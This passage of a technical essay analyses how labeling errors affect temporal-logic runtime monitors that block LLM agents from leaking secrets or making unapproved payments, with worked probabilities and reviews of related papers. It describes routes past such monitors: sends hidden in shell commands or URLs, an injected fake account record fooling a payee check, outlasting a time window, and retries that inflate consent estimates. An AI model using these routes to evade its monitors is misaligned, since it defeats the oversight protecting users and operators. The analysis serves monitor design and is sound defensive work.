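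A developer can reduce the 63% chance of a false approval by accepting approvals only from the user's messages. The recorded customer-service conversations that Kekatos and colleagues examined contain about seven user turns on average, and with seven chances for a false "yes" instead of 200, the figure falls to about 3.4%. The restriction would also have prevented the "ack" mistake in their keyword list. Each false approval switched off every later check in that run, and correcting the list raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

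A rule can also limit the damage by tying the permission to one object. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that lets an agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer, the lookup succeeded, and that customer owns the order. A wrong answer about one order gives the agent access to that order only. As in LeanGuard, the facts come from the application's own records, so wrong answers should also be rare.

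Security engineers have long preferred rules of this kind. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommend refusing access unless it is permitted. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

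The argument holds for a labeler that fails to return "yes" when it should. A customer whose approved payment is rejected will complain, but nobody complains about an undetected leak. The argument does not hold for a labeler that returns "yes" too easily, because a falsely approved payment looks like any other and nobody has a reason to check the log.

Language models that judge consent seem to err toward finding it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier recognized the dangerous action but accepted a consent signal that didn't cover it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A team with a permitting rule should therefore sample the payments that went through, since complaints will alert it only to the blocked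 ones.

### The label on the action itself

Both rules also depend on a label for the action they restrict. The monitor checks its stored bit only when the labeler labels the current call as a `send` or a `pay`. Otherwise, the call runs regardless of the bit's value.

| Proposition | Its role | A false "yes" causes | A false "no" causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_secret` | forbids later sends | false blocks of every later send | missed violations, unless another "yes" latches the monitor |
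| `approved` | permits later payments | missed violations for every later payment that nobody approved | false blocks, until the labeler recognizes an approval |
| `send`, `pay` | the action under the rule | a false block of that one call, if the bit stands against it | a missed violation, because the monitor never checks the call |

`once` does not make up for a missed action label. Suppose the labeler fails to recognize 5% of sends. In a session with one true read and one send at event 200, the miss rate is that 5% plus the 3.0% chance of an unset latch applied to the remaining 95%, or 7.8%. The risk grows with the number of sends. If a correctly latched agent attempts four, the chance that at least one goes unrecognized is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, and one is enough for a leak.

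Sends are easy to overlook because many tools can send. A shell command can post a file to a website, a script can do so several lines down, and a request that fetches a web page can carry a token in its URL. Anthropic's engineers tested their classifier on data-theft attempts that included such requests, as well as code pushes to untrusted servers. A labeler that looks for tool names such as "send_email" returns "no" for all of these sends.

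The keyword list used by Kekatos and colleagues recognized four of the six tools they had labeled by hand as sending data out. Of their 483 attack sequences, 136 ended in an action outside the five classes their rules covered, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar, so no rule applied to the final step. A labeler that classifies tools by name repeats its mistake on every call to the same tool.

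Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, but users skip some checks for convenience. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands. A call that matches such a rule runs without reaching the classifier. The agent's automatic mode ignores the broadest of these rules, including those that allow any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check.

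A cautious developer could instead treat every shell command as a send. This has no effect while the bit is false, because the rule then allows all sends. Once the bit latches to true, the monitor would also block commands that send nothing. In the ten-event session with the made-up access key, it would block the two test runs as well as the three real sends, so the agent could no longer check its own fix.

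Average error rates for any of these labels do not apply to inputs an adversary has chosen. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that lets an agent pay only payees it has already seen in account records. On clean recordings, a simple version of the check and a hardened one gave identical verdicts. The simple version also flagged 403 attacks, but adding a single line that imitated an account record made it accept the attacker in 94% of them.

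## How do resets, time windows and counts change the arithmetic?

In the running example, 63% of clean sessions latch because nothing can set the bit back to false. A developer who finds that rate too high can change the rule so that the condition expires, requires more than one "yes", covers fewer events, or ends when someone reviews the session. Each change reduces false blocks, and most also let some real leaks through. Even with correct labels, a weaker rule may allow a send that the original rule would have blocked, so a fair comparison measures every variant against the original rule and counts such a send as a leak.

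### Only the last k events

A window limits how far back the condition reaches, for example to "no sending within 20 events of reading a secret". The monitor then stores one number, the count of events since the last "yes". In a clean session, it blocks a send if the labeler returned a false "yes" at any of the last k events, the send included:

P(false block) = 1 − (1 − α)^k

With α = 0.5% and k = 20, the chance of a false block is 9.5%. Once the session is longer than the window, its length no longer matters. The chance is still 9.5% for a send at event 1,000, compared with 99.3% under the unlimited rule. It stays below 5% only if the window covers at most 10 events.

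The drawback is that the monitor ignores any true read older than k events. If the agent reads a token at event 100 and sends a message at event 200, the monitor usually lets the message through, although the token is still in the model's context. An agent could get past the rule by running 20 harmless commands, and a stretch of ordinary testing would have the same effect without any intent to evade.

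Time windows suit permissions better, because an approval can go out of date. Sankar and colleagues require confirmation within the previous ten minutes for sensitive operations on one of their two benchmarks. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule under which consent to a data export lasts 24 hours. Their monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. They wrote the logs for this test themselves, because none of the three agent benchmarks they examined records real timestamps.

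With a 20-event window on `approved`, the chance that an unapproved payment at event 200 goes through falls from 63% to 9.5%. If a genuine approval has expired, the user has to answer one more question.

### At least two reads

A developer could also require two "yes" labels before the monitor blocks anything. The monitor now has three states (no "yes" so far, one, and two or more). In a clean session it latches unless the labeler returns at most one false "yes":

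P(latched after n events) = 1 − (1 − α)^n − nα(1 − α)^(n−1)

In the running example, this lowers the figure from 63% to 26%. However, a single true read no longer latches the monitor by itself, even though one access token is enough for a leak. If the agent reads two secrets, the labeler has to catch both, and it misses at least one 15.4% of the time. The original rule failed only if the labeler missed both, which happened 0.64% of the time.

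Counts make more sense where the number itself is the limit. For example, one rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested flags an agent's third command to a physical device within six hours. Plain past-time logic can express "at least two reads so far" by nesting one `once` inside another. But it has no arithmetic for a rate over a rolling window, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts and information. A rule about such a rate needs a finite encoding or a richer logic with aggregation.

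Counting also makes a rule sensitive to faults in the log. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) describes noisy channels that can corrupt, drop, duplicate or reorder the events in a trace, and studies which rules are immune to which changes. If a retry makes the logger record one event twice, the value of `once` stays the same, but a condition requiring two reads can become true after only one. Corruption, which corresponds to a wrong label, can alter either result.

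### Every event, or only the last one

A single false "no" permanently breaks `always(p)`, which many papers write as "historically p", so the chance that it is wrongly broken after n events is 1 − (1 − β)^n. For the rule that every command runs inside the project folder, that chance is 57% after ten commands and 81% after twenty. The monitor misses a real breach only if the labeler returns a false "yes" at that command, which happens 0.5% of the time. With `once`, false "yes" labels accumulate instead, and a false "no" matters only at an event where p is true.

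Renaming the proposition to "ran outside the folder" would swap α and β back without changing any verdict. It is always the error rate on ordinary events that compounds, because a session has so many of them. For a rule about folders, that is the labeler's error rate on commands that stay inside the folder.

Errors do not compound with `previous`. If an agent may commit code only when the tests passed at the event just before, a wrong label on the test run affects only the verdict on the next event. The monitor wrongly blocks 8% of legitimate commits and wrongly allows 0.5% of the commits it should block, however long the session is. A wrongly blocked agent can rerun the tests and try again.

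The drawback is that any event in between breaks the condition. If the agent lists a directory after the tests pass, the monitor blocks the commit even when every label is correct. Sankar and colleagues define their version as the preceding relevant event and can restrict it to events about the same resource. "The previous look at this order" then means the last time the agent read that order, whatever else it has done since.

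### One bit per customer or conversation

Sankar and colleagues' system can apply the same restriction to `once`, so that it covers only events that share a user, a conversation or a resource, with a separate bit for each. In a clean session, the chance that a given bit has latched is 1 − (1 − α)^m, where m is the number of events in its scope. If a support agent handles ten customers in 200 events, with 20 events each, a false "yes" about one customer blocks messages only in that customer's conversation. Each conversation's bit has a 9.5% chance of latching.

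That equals the figure for a 20-event window, but the rule detects more because a read from long ago still counts if it belongs to the same conversation. The table compares the variants in two sessions of 200 events, each with one send, at event 200. The first session is clean. In the second, the agent reads one secret at event 100, in the same conversation as the send.

| Condition that blocks a send | False block in the clean session | Leak allowed in the other |
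|---|---|---|
| any earlier read | 63% | 3.0% |
| a read in the last 20 events | 9.5% | 90% |
| at least two reads | 26% | 40% |
| a read in the same 20-event conversation | 9.5% | 7.3% |

The last row assumes that a secret cannot move from one conversation to another. If a single model context serves all ten customers, the agent can repeat the first customer's card number to the tenth, and the tenth customer's bit is false. Separate bits are safe only if the agent also has a separate context for each customer.

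Permissions don't have this problem, because tying an approval to one object only makes the rule stricter about what the approval covers. On recorded banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues compared a general approval rule, which flagged every transfer, with their narrower rule that an agent may pay only known payees. The payee rule flagged 24% of harmless runs, down from 44% under the general rule, but it also detected fewer successful attacks, 70% compared with 79%.

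There were only 25 of those harmless runs. Across all the models in the benchmark, there were 700 harmless banking runs, and the narrower rule cleared 75 that the general one had flagged. This gain comes from applying a better rule to the same labels, so it adds to any reduction in labeling errors from the smaller scope.

### Clearing the bit

Under all these variants except `previous` and the window, a latched monitor stays latched within its scope. The operator `since` lets a later event clear the bit:

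`always(send → not (not cleared since read_secret))`

The agent may not send if it has read a secret and nobody has cleared the session since. The proposition `cleared` could mean that a person has reviewed the session and found no secret in it. At each event, the monitor sets the bit to true if the labeler returns "yes" for `read_secret`, sets it to false if the labeler returns "yes" only for `cleared`, and otherwise keeps the old value.

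In a clean session, the monitor moves between two states. From unlatched it moves to latched with probability α per event, and from latched it moves back with probability ρ, the chance that a review takes place at that event. In the long run the two flows must balance. If s is the share of time the monitor spends latched, then (1 − s)α = sρ, and so

s = α / (α + ρ)

At ρ = 2%, or one review every 50 events on average, s is 20%. The probability that the monitor is latched approaches this level quickly, reaching 19.9% by event 200. Because the monitor starts unlatched, it blocks slightly less than that, 16% of sends at random positions, compared with 37% without reviews. This takes about four reviews per session, so the reduction depends on how much time people have for reviewing.

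The clearing event also has to remove the reason for the block. A review does this if it finds that the "secret" was a made-up key. If the secret is real, it stays in the model's context after the review, so clearing the bit allows the agent to send it.

For permissions, the restricted action itself can serve as the clearing event. In `always(pay → previous(not pay since approved))`, each payment uses up the approval before it, so one false "approved" label lets through at most one payment. With plain `once`, it would let through every later payment. Sankar and colleagues' confirmations are likewise valid for a single use, and only for the exact action, arguments and resource that the user saw.

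Something has to detect the clearing event, whatever it is. If a language model decides whether a user's message counts as a clearance, it will sometimes return a false "yes". If it does so on 0.5% of events, 39% of 100-event stretches will contain at least one false "yes". A false "cleared" label unlatches a monitor that had latched correctly, which cannot happen under the plain `once` rule.

### Restarting after every violation

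Alamdari and colleagues use a different kind of reset, which needs no clearing event. After each event, their basic monitor rewrites the rule into what the rest of the session still has to satisfy. Because their logic looks forward, the running rule becomes "once the agent has read a secret, it never sends anything from then on". After a "yes" for `read_secret`, the rewritten rule includes a ban on sending. If the agent then sends something, the rewritten rule becomes "false", and the monitor reports a violation at that event and every later one.

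Alamdari and colleagues consider this overly zealous, partly because labeling functions can be imprecise. Their second version, TRAC with Reset, restores the original rule and clears its record of supporting events whenever it reports that the rule has been violated or satisfied. It can then count how often an agent breaks a rule, while the basic version detects only the first violation.

In the ten-event session with the made-up access key, the false "yes" at event 4 would make this monitor report a violation at event 6, when the agent asks a colleague a question. The monitor would then restart, so the push at event 8 and the message at event 10 would both pass, and one false label would cause at most one false block.

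The same holds for correct labels. Suppose the agent reads a real secret at event 80, the labeler notices, and the agent sends messages at events 120, 160 and 200. The monitor flags the first message and restarts. Each of the other two has an 82% chance of passing, because only a false "yes" would stop it. One flag may be enough for someone auditing a log. But if the monitor is used to block tool calls, it would stop a leak only until the agent tried again, and some agents retry blocked calls repeatedly.

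### From a rule to a Markov chain

All the formulas above come from the same Markov-chain method as the earlier missed-violation formula. This method works for any rule that a monitor can check with a fixed amount of memory.

1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a list of the monitor's possible states with a table giving the next state for each label. `once` and `since` need two states, a count of two needs three, and a window of 20 events needs 21.
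2. For each kind of true event, look up in the labeler's confusion matrix how often it returns each label.
3. Replace the labels in the automaton's table with these probabilities. The result is a Markov chain over the monitor's states.
4. Follow the chain through the session and read off the probability of each state when the agent tries to send.

For the rule with `since`, let α′ and β′ be the false positive and false negative rates of the `cleared` labeler. A clear at one event has no effect if the labeler also returns "yes" for `read_secret` there, so the chain has these probabilities of being latched after an event:

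| True event | If unlatched before | If latched before |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | α | 1 − (1 − α)α′ |
| secret read | 1 − β | 1 − βα′ |
| review that clears | α | 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β′) |

Suppose α = α′ = 0.5% and β = β′ = 8%. In one session, the agent reads a secret at event 100 and sends a message at event 200, and nobody reviews anything. After the first 99 ordinary events, there is a 32% chance that false labels have left the monitor latched. The true read raises this to 95%. Over the next 100 events, false "cleared" labels lower it to 66%, so the monitor allows the leak 34% of the time. A plain `once` rule would allow it 3.0% of the time.

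In a clean session, the false "cleared" labels also undo false latches, which lowers the chance of a false block at event 200 from 63% to 43%. If the agent reads a secret at event 100 and a person properly clears the session at event 150, a monitor with correct labels would allow the message. The actual monitor blocks it 24% of the time, mostly because of new false "yes" labels after the review.

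A developer can avoid most of these errors by taking `cleared` from a button that only a reviewer can press. When α′ is zero, the monitor misses the read at event 100 exactly as often as plain `once` does.

These calculations fix the true events in advance. To average over many sessions, a developer also needs a model of which events agents produce. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures during agents' runs, fits an automaton to recorded runs and turns it into a Markov chain with two end states, success and failure. The accuracy of its probabilities depends on how well the fitted transitions describe future runs. A developer could run such a chain alongside two copies of the monitor, one using the true labels and one using the labeler's. Each disagreement between the copies at a send is either a false block or a missed violation.

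### The method applied to vehicles

Researchers developed this method for vehicles before anyone applied temporal rules to language-model agents. Badithela and colleagues studied a simulated car approaching a sidewalk. The car must stop just before the sidewalk if a pedestrian is there, must not stop at that point otherwise, and must never stop earlier. At each step a classifier returns "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", the controller treats the label as correct, and the car changes its speed by at most one unit.

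For each state of the car and each possible answer, their algorithm looks up the state the controller would move the car to. It then adds the probability of that answer, taken from the confusion matrix, to the transition between the two states. They prove that a temporal rule has the same probability on this chain as it has for the car itself. A standard program for analyzing Markov chains then computes that probability.

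In the first confusion matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, mislabels the pedestrian as an object twice and detects nothing three times. In general, a car that starts faster is less likely to stop in time, because it has fewer steps in which to recover from a wrong label.

A car that starts at its top speed of 10 has to slow down at each of nine steps and then recognize the pedestrian at the tenth. The controller also slows down for objects, so at the first nine steps the pedestrian can be labeled as either a pedestrian or an object. The probability of stopping is (12/15)^9 × 10/15, or about 9% (the paper prints 0.895 instead of 0.0895). As with false latches, one kind of mistake hides part of the damage caused by another.

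The researchers also varied the classifier's precision (the share of its "pedestrian" answers that are right) and recall (the share of pedestrians it recognizes). With high recall and low precision, the car stopped more often both for pedestrians and when nobody was there. The researchers conclude that maximizing either measure cannot satisfy all the rules.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers airplanes along taxiways in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They estimated the confusion matrices from 11,108 camera images. When the plane pointed straight ahead, the network classified its direction correctly 67.5% of the time and as turned to one side 30.4% of the time.

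Because such estimates come from a limited sample, they also computed confidence intervals for the chance that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Computing the probability alone over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, but computing the intervals for more than four steps exceeded the two-hour limit.

Their analysis assumes that the test images represent what the camera will see and that this doesn't change over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this assumption by building a separate probability model of the network's answers for each environment condition.

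Agents need something similar, because one average α can cover sessions with very different error rates. Suppose the labeler errs on 8.1% of settings templates and on 0.1% of everything else. Half of the clean sessions open 20 templates each, and the other half open none. The average α is still 0.5%, but the monitor latches in 85% of the sessions with templates and in 18% of those without. Overall, it latches in 51% of clean sessions, below the 63% that the average rate predicts, and teams who work with templates get most of the wrong verdicts.

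## What if labeling errors repeat, and can a monitor track probabilities?

Most of the figures so far rest on the assumption that labeling errors are independent, so a labeler that misreads a file at event 30 is no more likely than usual to misread it again at event 90. Few labelers behave like that. A pattern match returns the same answer whenever it runs on the same text, and so does a typical trained classifier. A language model's answers can vary between runs, but the features that made a sample key look real the first time are still in the file the second time, so the model is more likely than usual to repeat the error.

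### Errors that belong to a file

Suppose the agent in the running example spends a clean session of 200 events reading 40 distinct files, five times each on average. The labeler misreads 0.5% of files, and it misreads those files every time. The session latches only if at least one of the 40 files is a misread one:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 = 18%

The formula for independent errors gave 63% because it counted 200 chances for a mistake where there are only 40. The average α per event is 0.5% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from α alone which figure to expect. To keep false latches at 5% of clean sessions, the labeler's α can now be at most about 0.13% per file, five times the earlier limit.

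A tester then has to count files instead of events. Sixty clean sessions that all open the same 40 files contain 12,000 events but only 40 independent trials. If none of the files produces a false "yes", the tester can be 95% confident only that α is below about 7%.

Sessions in the same repository also share labeling errors. If a team's agents open the same 40 files in every session, either all of the team's clean sessions latch or none do, and there is an 18% chance that all of them do. These repeated errors are easy to fix, because adding the misread file to an exception list corrects every later session. An exception list doesn't help with random errors.

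Repetition also makes the formula β^m too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each read gives the labeler an independent chance to catch the file. If misses depend on the file and the agent opens the same credentials file three times, the labeler catches it all three times or never, so the miss rate stays at 8%. Repetition produces fewer false latches too, so the monitor stops fewer leaks by accident. The table assumes 40 distinct files and one send at event 200.

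| | Independent errors | Errors that belong to a file |
|---|---|---|
| Clean session latches | 63% | 18% |
| Leak allowed, agent reads one secret file once | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| Leak allowed, agent reads the same secret file three times | 0.02% | 6.6% |

A developer can partly choose which of the two columns applies. If the labeler is a language model whose answers vary, the monitor can store its first answer for each file's exact contents and reuse it. This lowers false latches to 18%, but the monitor loses its extra chances to recognize a secret. Most developers would probably accept that, since the protection they lose in the one-read case is mostly accidental.

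Asking the customer again may not recover a missed approval either. If the labeler fails to recognize "fine by me" as consent and the customer repeats it, the payment stays blocked.

### Errors that cluster in some sessions

Errors can also concentrate in certain sessions. Suppose the labeler returns a false "yes" on 5% of the clean events in one session out of ten and on none in the others. The average α is still 0.5%. Nearly all the affected sessions latch (1 − 0.95^200 is over 99.99%), so about 10% of clean sessions latch. For a given average α, differences between sessions always lower the share that latch, as in the earlier example with settings templates.

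The affected tenth of sessions probably involves a recognizable kind of work, such as testing a secret scanner or maintaining a library of sample configurations. The monitor wrongly blocks about 90% of sends by developers who do that work, and none of their colleagues' sends. If a company pilots the monitor on 20 random sessions, there is a 12% chance that none is affected. If it pilots the monitor with one team that does other work, it will see no false blocks.

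Misses cluster in the same way. A labeler may recognize the key formats of every large cloud provider and miss every token in a company's own format. If those tokens make up 8% of the secrets that agents read, β is 8%, and all the misses are tokens in that format.

### A probability in place of a yes or no

A monitor that stores one bit throws away how sure the labeler was. It could instead store a probability for each state the rule can be in. This set of probabilities is called a belief. After each event, the monitor updates it as follows:

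belief in state u now = sum, over every earlier state v and every label that moves the rule from v to u, of (belief in v before) × (probability of that label now)

The rule with `once` has two states, so one number b, the belief that the rule is latched, is enough. If p is the probability that the current event read a secret, the update becomes

b now = b before + (1 − b before) × p

At each step, the latched state keeps its probability and gains a share p of the remainder. Suppose the agent opens three files whose probabilities of holding a secret are 10%, 2% and 30%. The belief that the agent has seen a secret goes from 0 to 10%, then 11.8%, then 38%. A labeler that returned "yes" only above 50% would have returned "no" for all three files and left the bit false, despite the 38% chance that the agent has seen a secret.

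If a labeler returns only yes or no, Bayes' rule can convert its answers into probabilities for the same update. In the running example, where one event in 10,000 reads a secret, the chance that an event read a secret is 1.8% after a "yes" and 0.0008% after a "no". After 200 events with a single "yes", the monitor's belief that a secret has been read is 2.0%, whereas the ordinary monitor would have latched. The belief needed to block a send is a separate decision that depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

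Under this update, the belief in `once` can rise but never fall. A rule with `since` allows it to drop. If r is the probability of a read at this event and c the probability of a clearance, then

b now = r + (1 − r) × (1 − c) × b before

### How the belief goes wrong

The analysis of these updates comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward machine is an automaton that defines the reward when it depends on what the agent did earlier, for instance "pick up the package, then return home, and never run a red light". It reads yes/no labels and changes state, just as a monitor does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, asked what happens when the labels are uncertain. They compared three ways to track the machine's state:

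- Naive: take the most likely label as a fact and move to the next state. This is the ordinary monitor.
- Independent Belief Updating (IBU): keep a belief and apply the formula above at every step.
- Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM): train a model that looks at the whole history and outputs the belief over states directly.

They call a method consistent if it produces exactly the right belief when given an ideal labeler of the kind it uses. All three methods are consistent when the agent can observe everything that determines the labels, because an ideal labeler would then make no mistakes. When some of that information is hidden, only TDM is consistent.

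Their counterexamples are easy to adapt to secrets. Suppose the agent opens a file containing a string that, judging from the text, is equally likely to be a live key or a dummy. The correct probability that it is live is 50%, but Naive can only represent 0% or 100%. If a later event reveals that the string was a dummy, the correct probability falls to zero, but under IBU it stays at 50% or more because the formula cannot move probability out of the latched state.

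Li and colleagues illustrate another, less obvious failure of IBU with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. At one cell, the robot assigns a 30% probability to gold. After one dig there, IBU gives a 30% probability that the robot has gold. A second dig in the same cell raises this to 51%, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7^k. The correct probability stays at 30% because the cell either holds gold or doesn't, however many times the robot digs.

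After training, the Naive robot dug at a nearby pyrite cell with a 60% estimated chance of gold, then went straight to the depot. The IBU robot dug repeatedly in the same places. For TDM in this small example, the researchers updated the belief only the first time the robot dug in a cell, and the robot then tried several different cells.

In the other environments, the researchers trained neural networks as labelers on 2,000 recorded episodes per environment. One environment was a simulated road with a traffic light and a forward-facing camera. Under Naive, the agent learned to drive through the intersection in reverse. It couldn't see the light that way, and because the chance of red was below 50%, the label was always "no violation". IBU and TDM both learned to wait for green.

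In a kitchen environment, the ranking changed. The agent had to make sure three chores were done before leaving the house, and each had a one-in-three chance of being done already. While the agent was outside the kitchen, IBU treated every time step as a new one-in-three chance that a chore was done. Its estimated probability for each chore followed 1 − (2/3)^t, which reaches 98% after ten steps, so the agent wandered around outside the kitchen and never did the chores. Naive succeeded through a lucky error, because it labeled every chore as not done and the agent therefore went in to look.

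Averaged over eight runs, TDM performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments. An agent that had memory but no reward machine made little progress in any environment. In the fourth, where a robot car had to touch pillars of a named color, all three methods learned to solve the task. But when the researchers tested the beliefs on 100 recorded episodes, only TDM tracked the state accurately in that environment. The car could make up for a poor belief by driving closer to a pillar until its label was no longer in doubt.

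### Twenty readings of one file

The error in the gold-mining example can also occur with a rule about secrets. Suppose the labeler gives a settings file a 10% chance of containing a real password, and the agent opens the file 20 times.

| Times read | Belief under independent updating | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

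If the monitor blocks sends once the belief passes 50%, the seventh reading blocks them, although the agent has learned nothing since the first.

For 20 different files, each with its own 10% chance, 88% would be correct. So the monitor has to know whether it is looking at something new. A simple repair is to keep one probability per distinct file and compute

b = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_d)

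over the d files opened so far. Reopening a file changes nothing. The monitor can also revise an entry, so if a reviewer confirms that the third file holds placeholders, p₃ becomes zero and the belief falls. This costs 40 numbers in place of one, which is hardly a burden.

The repair works less well when files are similar but not identical. If a script generated the 20 settings files from one template, they probably all hold real passwords or all hold placeholders, and the right answer is still close to 10%. A log file that grows by a line between readings is partly the same content and partly new. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on small grids also counted each location only once. They train a model on whole histories because, they say, counting this way does not scale to environments where labels are linked between states that are similar but not identical.

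Counting the same evidence twice can also make a monitor too confident that a file is safe. If the labeler returns "no" for the file with a 10% chance of containing a real password, Bayes' rule with β = 8% lowers that chance to 0.9%. If the agent reopens the file, the labeler returns "no" again and the monitor applies Bayes' rule a second time, the chance drops to 0.07%. But if the labeler's misses depend only on the file, it was certain to repeat its first "no", so the second adds no information and the chance should stay at 0.9%.

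### Measured error rates

To turn labels into beliefs, a monitor needs α, β and the proposition's base rate. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) gives each proposition its own sensor with known α and β. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends that work and estimates the base rates from how often each proposition occurs. It also assumes that the probability of a proposition depends only on its own sensor's output at that step, and that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended in success or failure.

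Their method learns the reward machine from noisy recordings and then trains an agent on an IBU-style belief. It solved all three office-delivery tasks at sensor confidences of 100% and 90%. At 80%, it fell short only on the hardest task, visiting four locations in order. When the sequence was extended to five locations at that confidence, performance collapsed, because longer sequences left fewer recordings free of errors. A method that treated the labels as facts did well without noise but much worse with it.

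In one experiment, the learned machine beat the correct handwritten one. With several noisy sensors, every step added a little belief that the task was already finished, and the training program ended an episode once the belief in a final state reached 50%. Over 500 steps, adding 0.14% per step is enough to reach that threshold. The learned machine accumulated this false belief more slowly. The buildup works the same way as a false latch, and changing the rule's structure reduced it without improving the sensors.

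Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem that Li and colleagues found. In their example, a sensor that is right 99% of the time detects a coffee machine, but coffee machines are so rare that the belief that one is there rises only to 65%. If the agent stays in the same place for two more identical readings, the belief climbs to 96%. They report that this made little practical difference in their experiments, possibly because a trained agent in these environments has little reason to stay in one place. A coding agent, however, reopens the same files repeatedly. When they replaced their simulated sensors with trained classifiers whose accuracy varied by proposition, agents did worse even when the reward machine was correct.

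Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, replace the sensors with a vision-language model that takes images and answers one question per proposition. They measure each proposition's true and false positive rates (1 − β and α) against correct labels on a sample of recordings. Their belief update also uses a prior probability for each combination of labels in each state of the machine. In a grid world where every object has both a color and a shape, the prior rules out "red" with no shape. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, if the model reports only "red", the belief that the agent has not reached a red object is 94%. If it reports both "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has reached a red object is 84%.

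They compared the methods on a simulated robot arm, averaging over five runs. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Naive | IBU | Belief with measured rates and prior | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

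The vision-language model was right 59% of the time about whether the window was open and 99% of the time about whether the cube was in the drawer, so a single average would have misrepresented its accuracy on both. The comparison favors the full method somewhat, because Naive and IBU ran on simpler reward machines without the extra states that the prior uses. In two other environments the labels were nearly always right, and all the methods performed similarly.

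Parac, Ardon and colleagues then started from correct labels in a task with ordering constraints and flipped each proposition's label independently with a fixed probability.

| Labels flipped | Episodes where Naive lost track of the state | Naive succeeds | IBU succeeds | Belief succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

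The second column tests the formula for independent errors. If a flip would do damage in about 30 labels per episode, 1 − (1 − ε)^30 gives 14%, 45% and 79% for the three flip rates ε. Naive's success rate falls almost exactly in line with its tracking failures.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute IBU's collapse to a flat prior, which treats true and false as equally likely before the label arrives. Repeated errors can't be the cause here, since the flips were independent. A flat prior would also ruin a monitor that tracks whether an agent has read a secret. With α = 0.5%, β = 8% and a flat prior, each "no" leaves a 7.4% chance that the event read a secret. After ten events, all labeled "no", the estimated chance that at least one read a secret is 54%. With the correct base rate of one in 10,000, that estimate is under 0.01%.

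The belief method tolerated some error in the assumed flip rate. Assuming half the true rate did no harm, and assuming double the rate lowered success by two percentage points when 2% of labels were wrong. But when 5% were wrong, assuming double the rate cut success from 52% to zero. If a team measures α on ordinary files and then runs the monitor on repositories full of sample keys, its estimate will be off by much more than a factor of two.

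### From a reward to a block

The same arithmetic applies to tool calls, because a rule with `once` is a two-state reward machine. Each proposition still needs its own error rates and base rate.

Parac and colleagues' method uses the belief to set a reward, which can be fractional. When a step raises the belief in failure by ten percentage points, the agent receives a tenth of the full penalty, and over many episodes the errors tend to average out. A monitor, though, has to either block a message or let it through, and if it lets a token leak, handling the next hundred messages correctly doesn't undo the leak.

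*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) comes closer to a verdict. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between hidden states, which an observer infers from a stream of noisy observations. The monitor should raise an alarm exactly when the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. The paper gives the first method for building such monitors as finite automata that are correct by construction. It also proves that checking whether a given automaton ever misjudges a stream is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The monitors are correct only relative to the model. If the model treats 20 readings of a file as 20 independent observations, a verified monitor will reproduce the 88%.

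Training data is another obstacle for TDM, which needs recordings with the true state of the rule at every step. A simulator provides that state automatically, but for agents someone would have to establish whether each suspicious string was a live credential. Secrets are also rare. If 2% of sessions contain one, 2,000 recorded sessions hold about 40 examples. Each new rule would also need a new model. Li and colleagues list both task-specific training and rare transitions as limitations of TDM. They also found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, labeled the traffic-light images nearly as well as a model trained for the purpose. That is encouraging for developers without training data, although GPT-4o's labels could be used only with Naive and IBU.

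Li and colleagues rewarded their agents for true outcomes during training and supplied the belief only as an input. The belief's mistakes still shaped what the agents learned, as with the robot that kept digging in the same places. Deployed coding agents usually aren't trained against their monitors, but they do retry what a monitor blocks, and some retries change the belief. The risk is greatest for rules that need an approval. Suppose a customer writes an ambiguous sentence that the labeler rates as 10% likely to be consent, and the agent quotes it in each of its next 19 messages. If the labeler reads those messages too, a monitor that treats each label as independent evidence will put the probability that the customer approved the payment at 88%. If the monitor counts only distinct messages from the customer, the probability stays at 10%.

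## What have experiments on agents measured?

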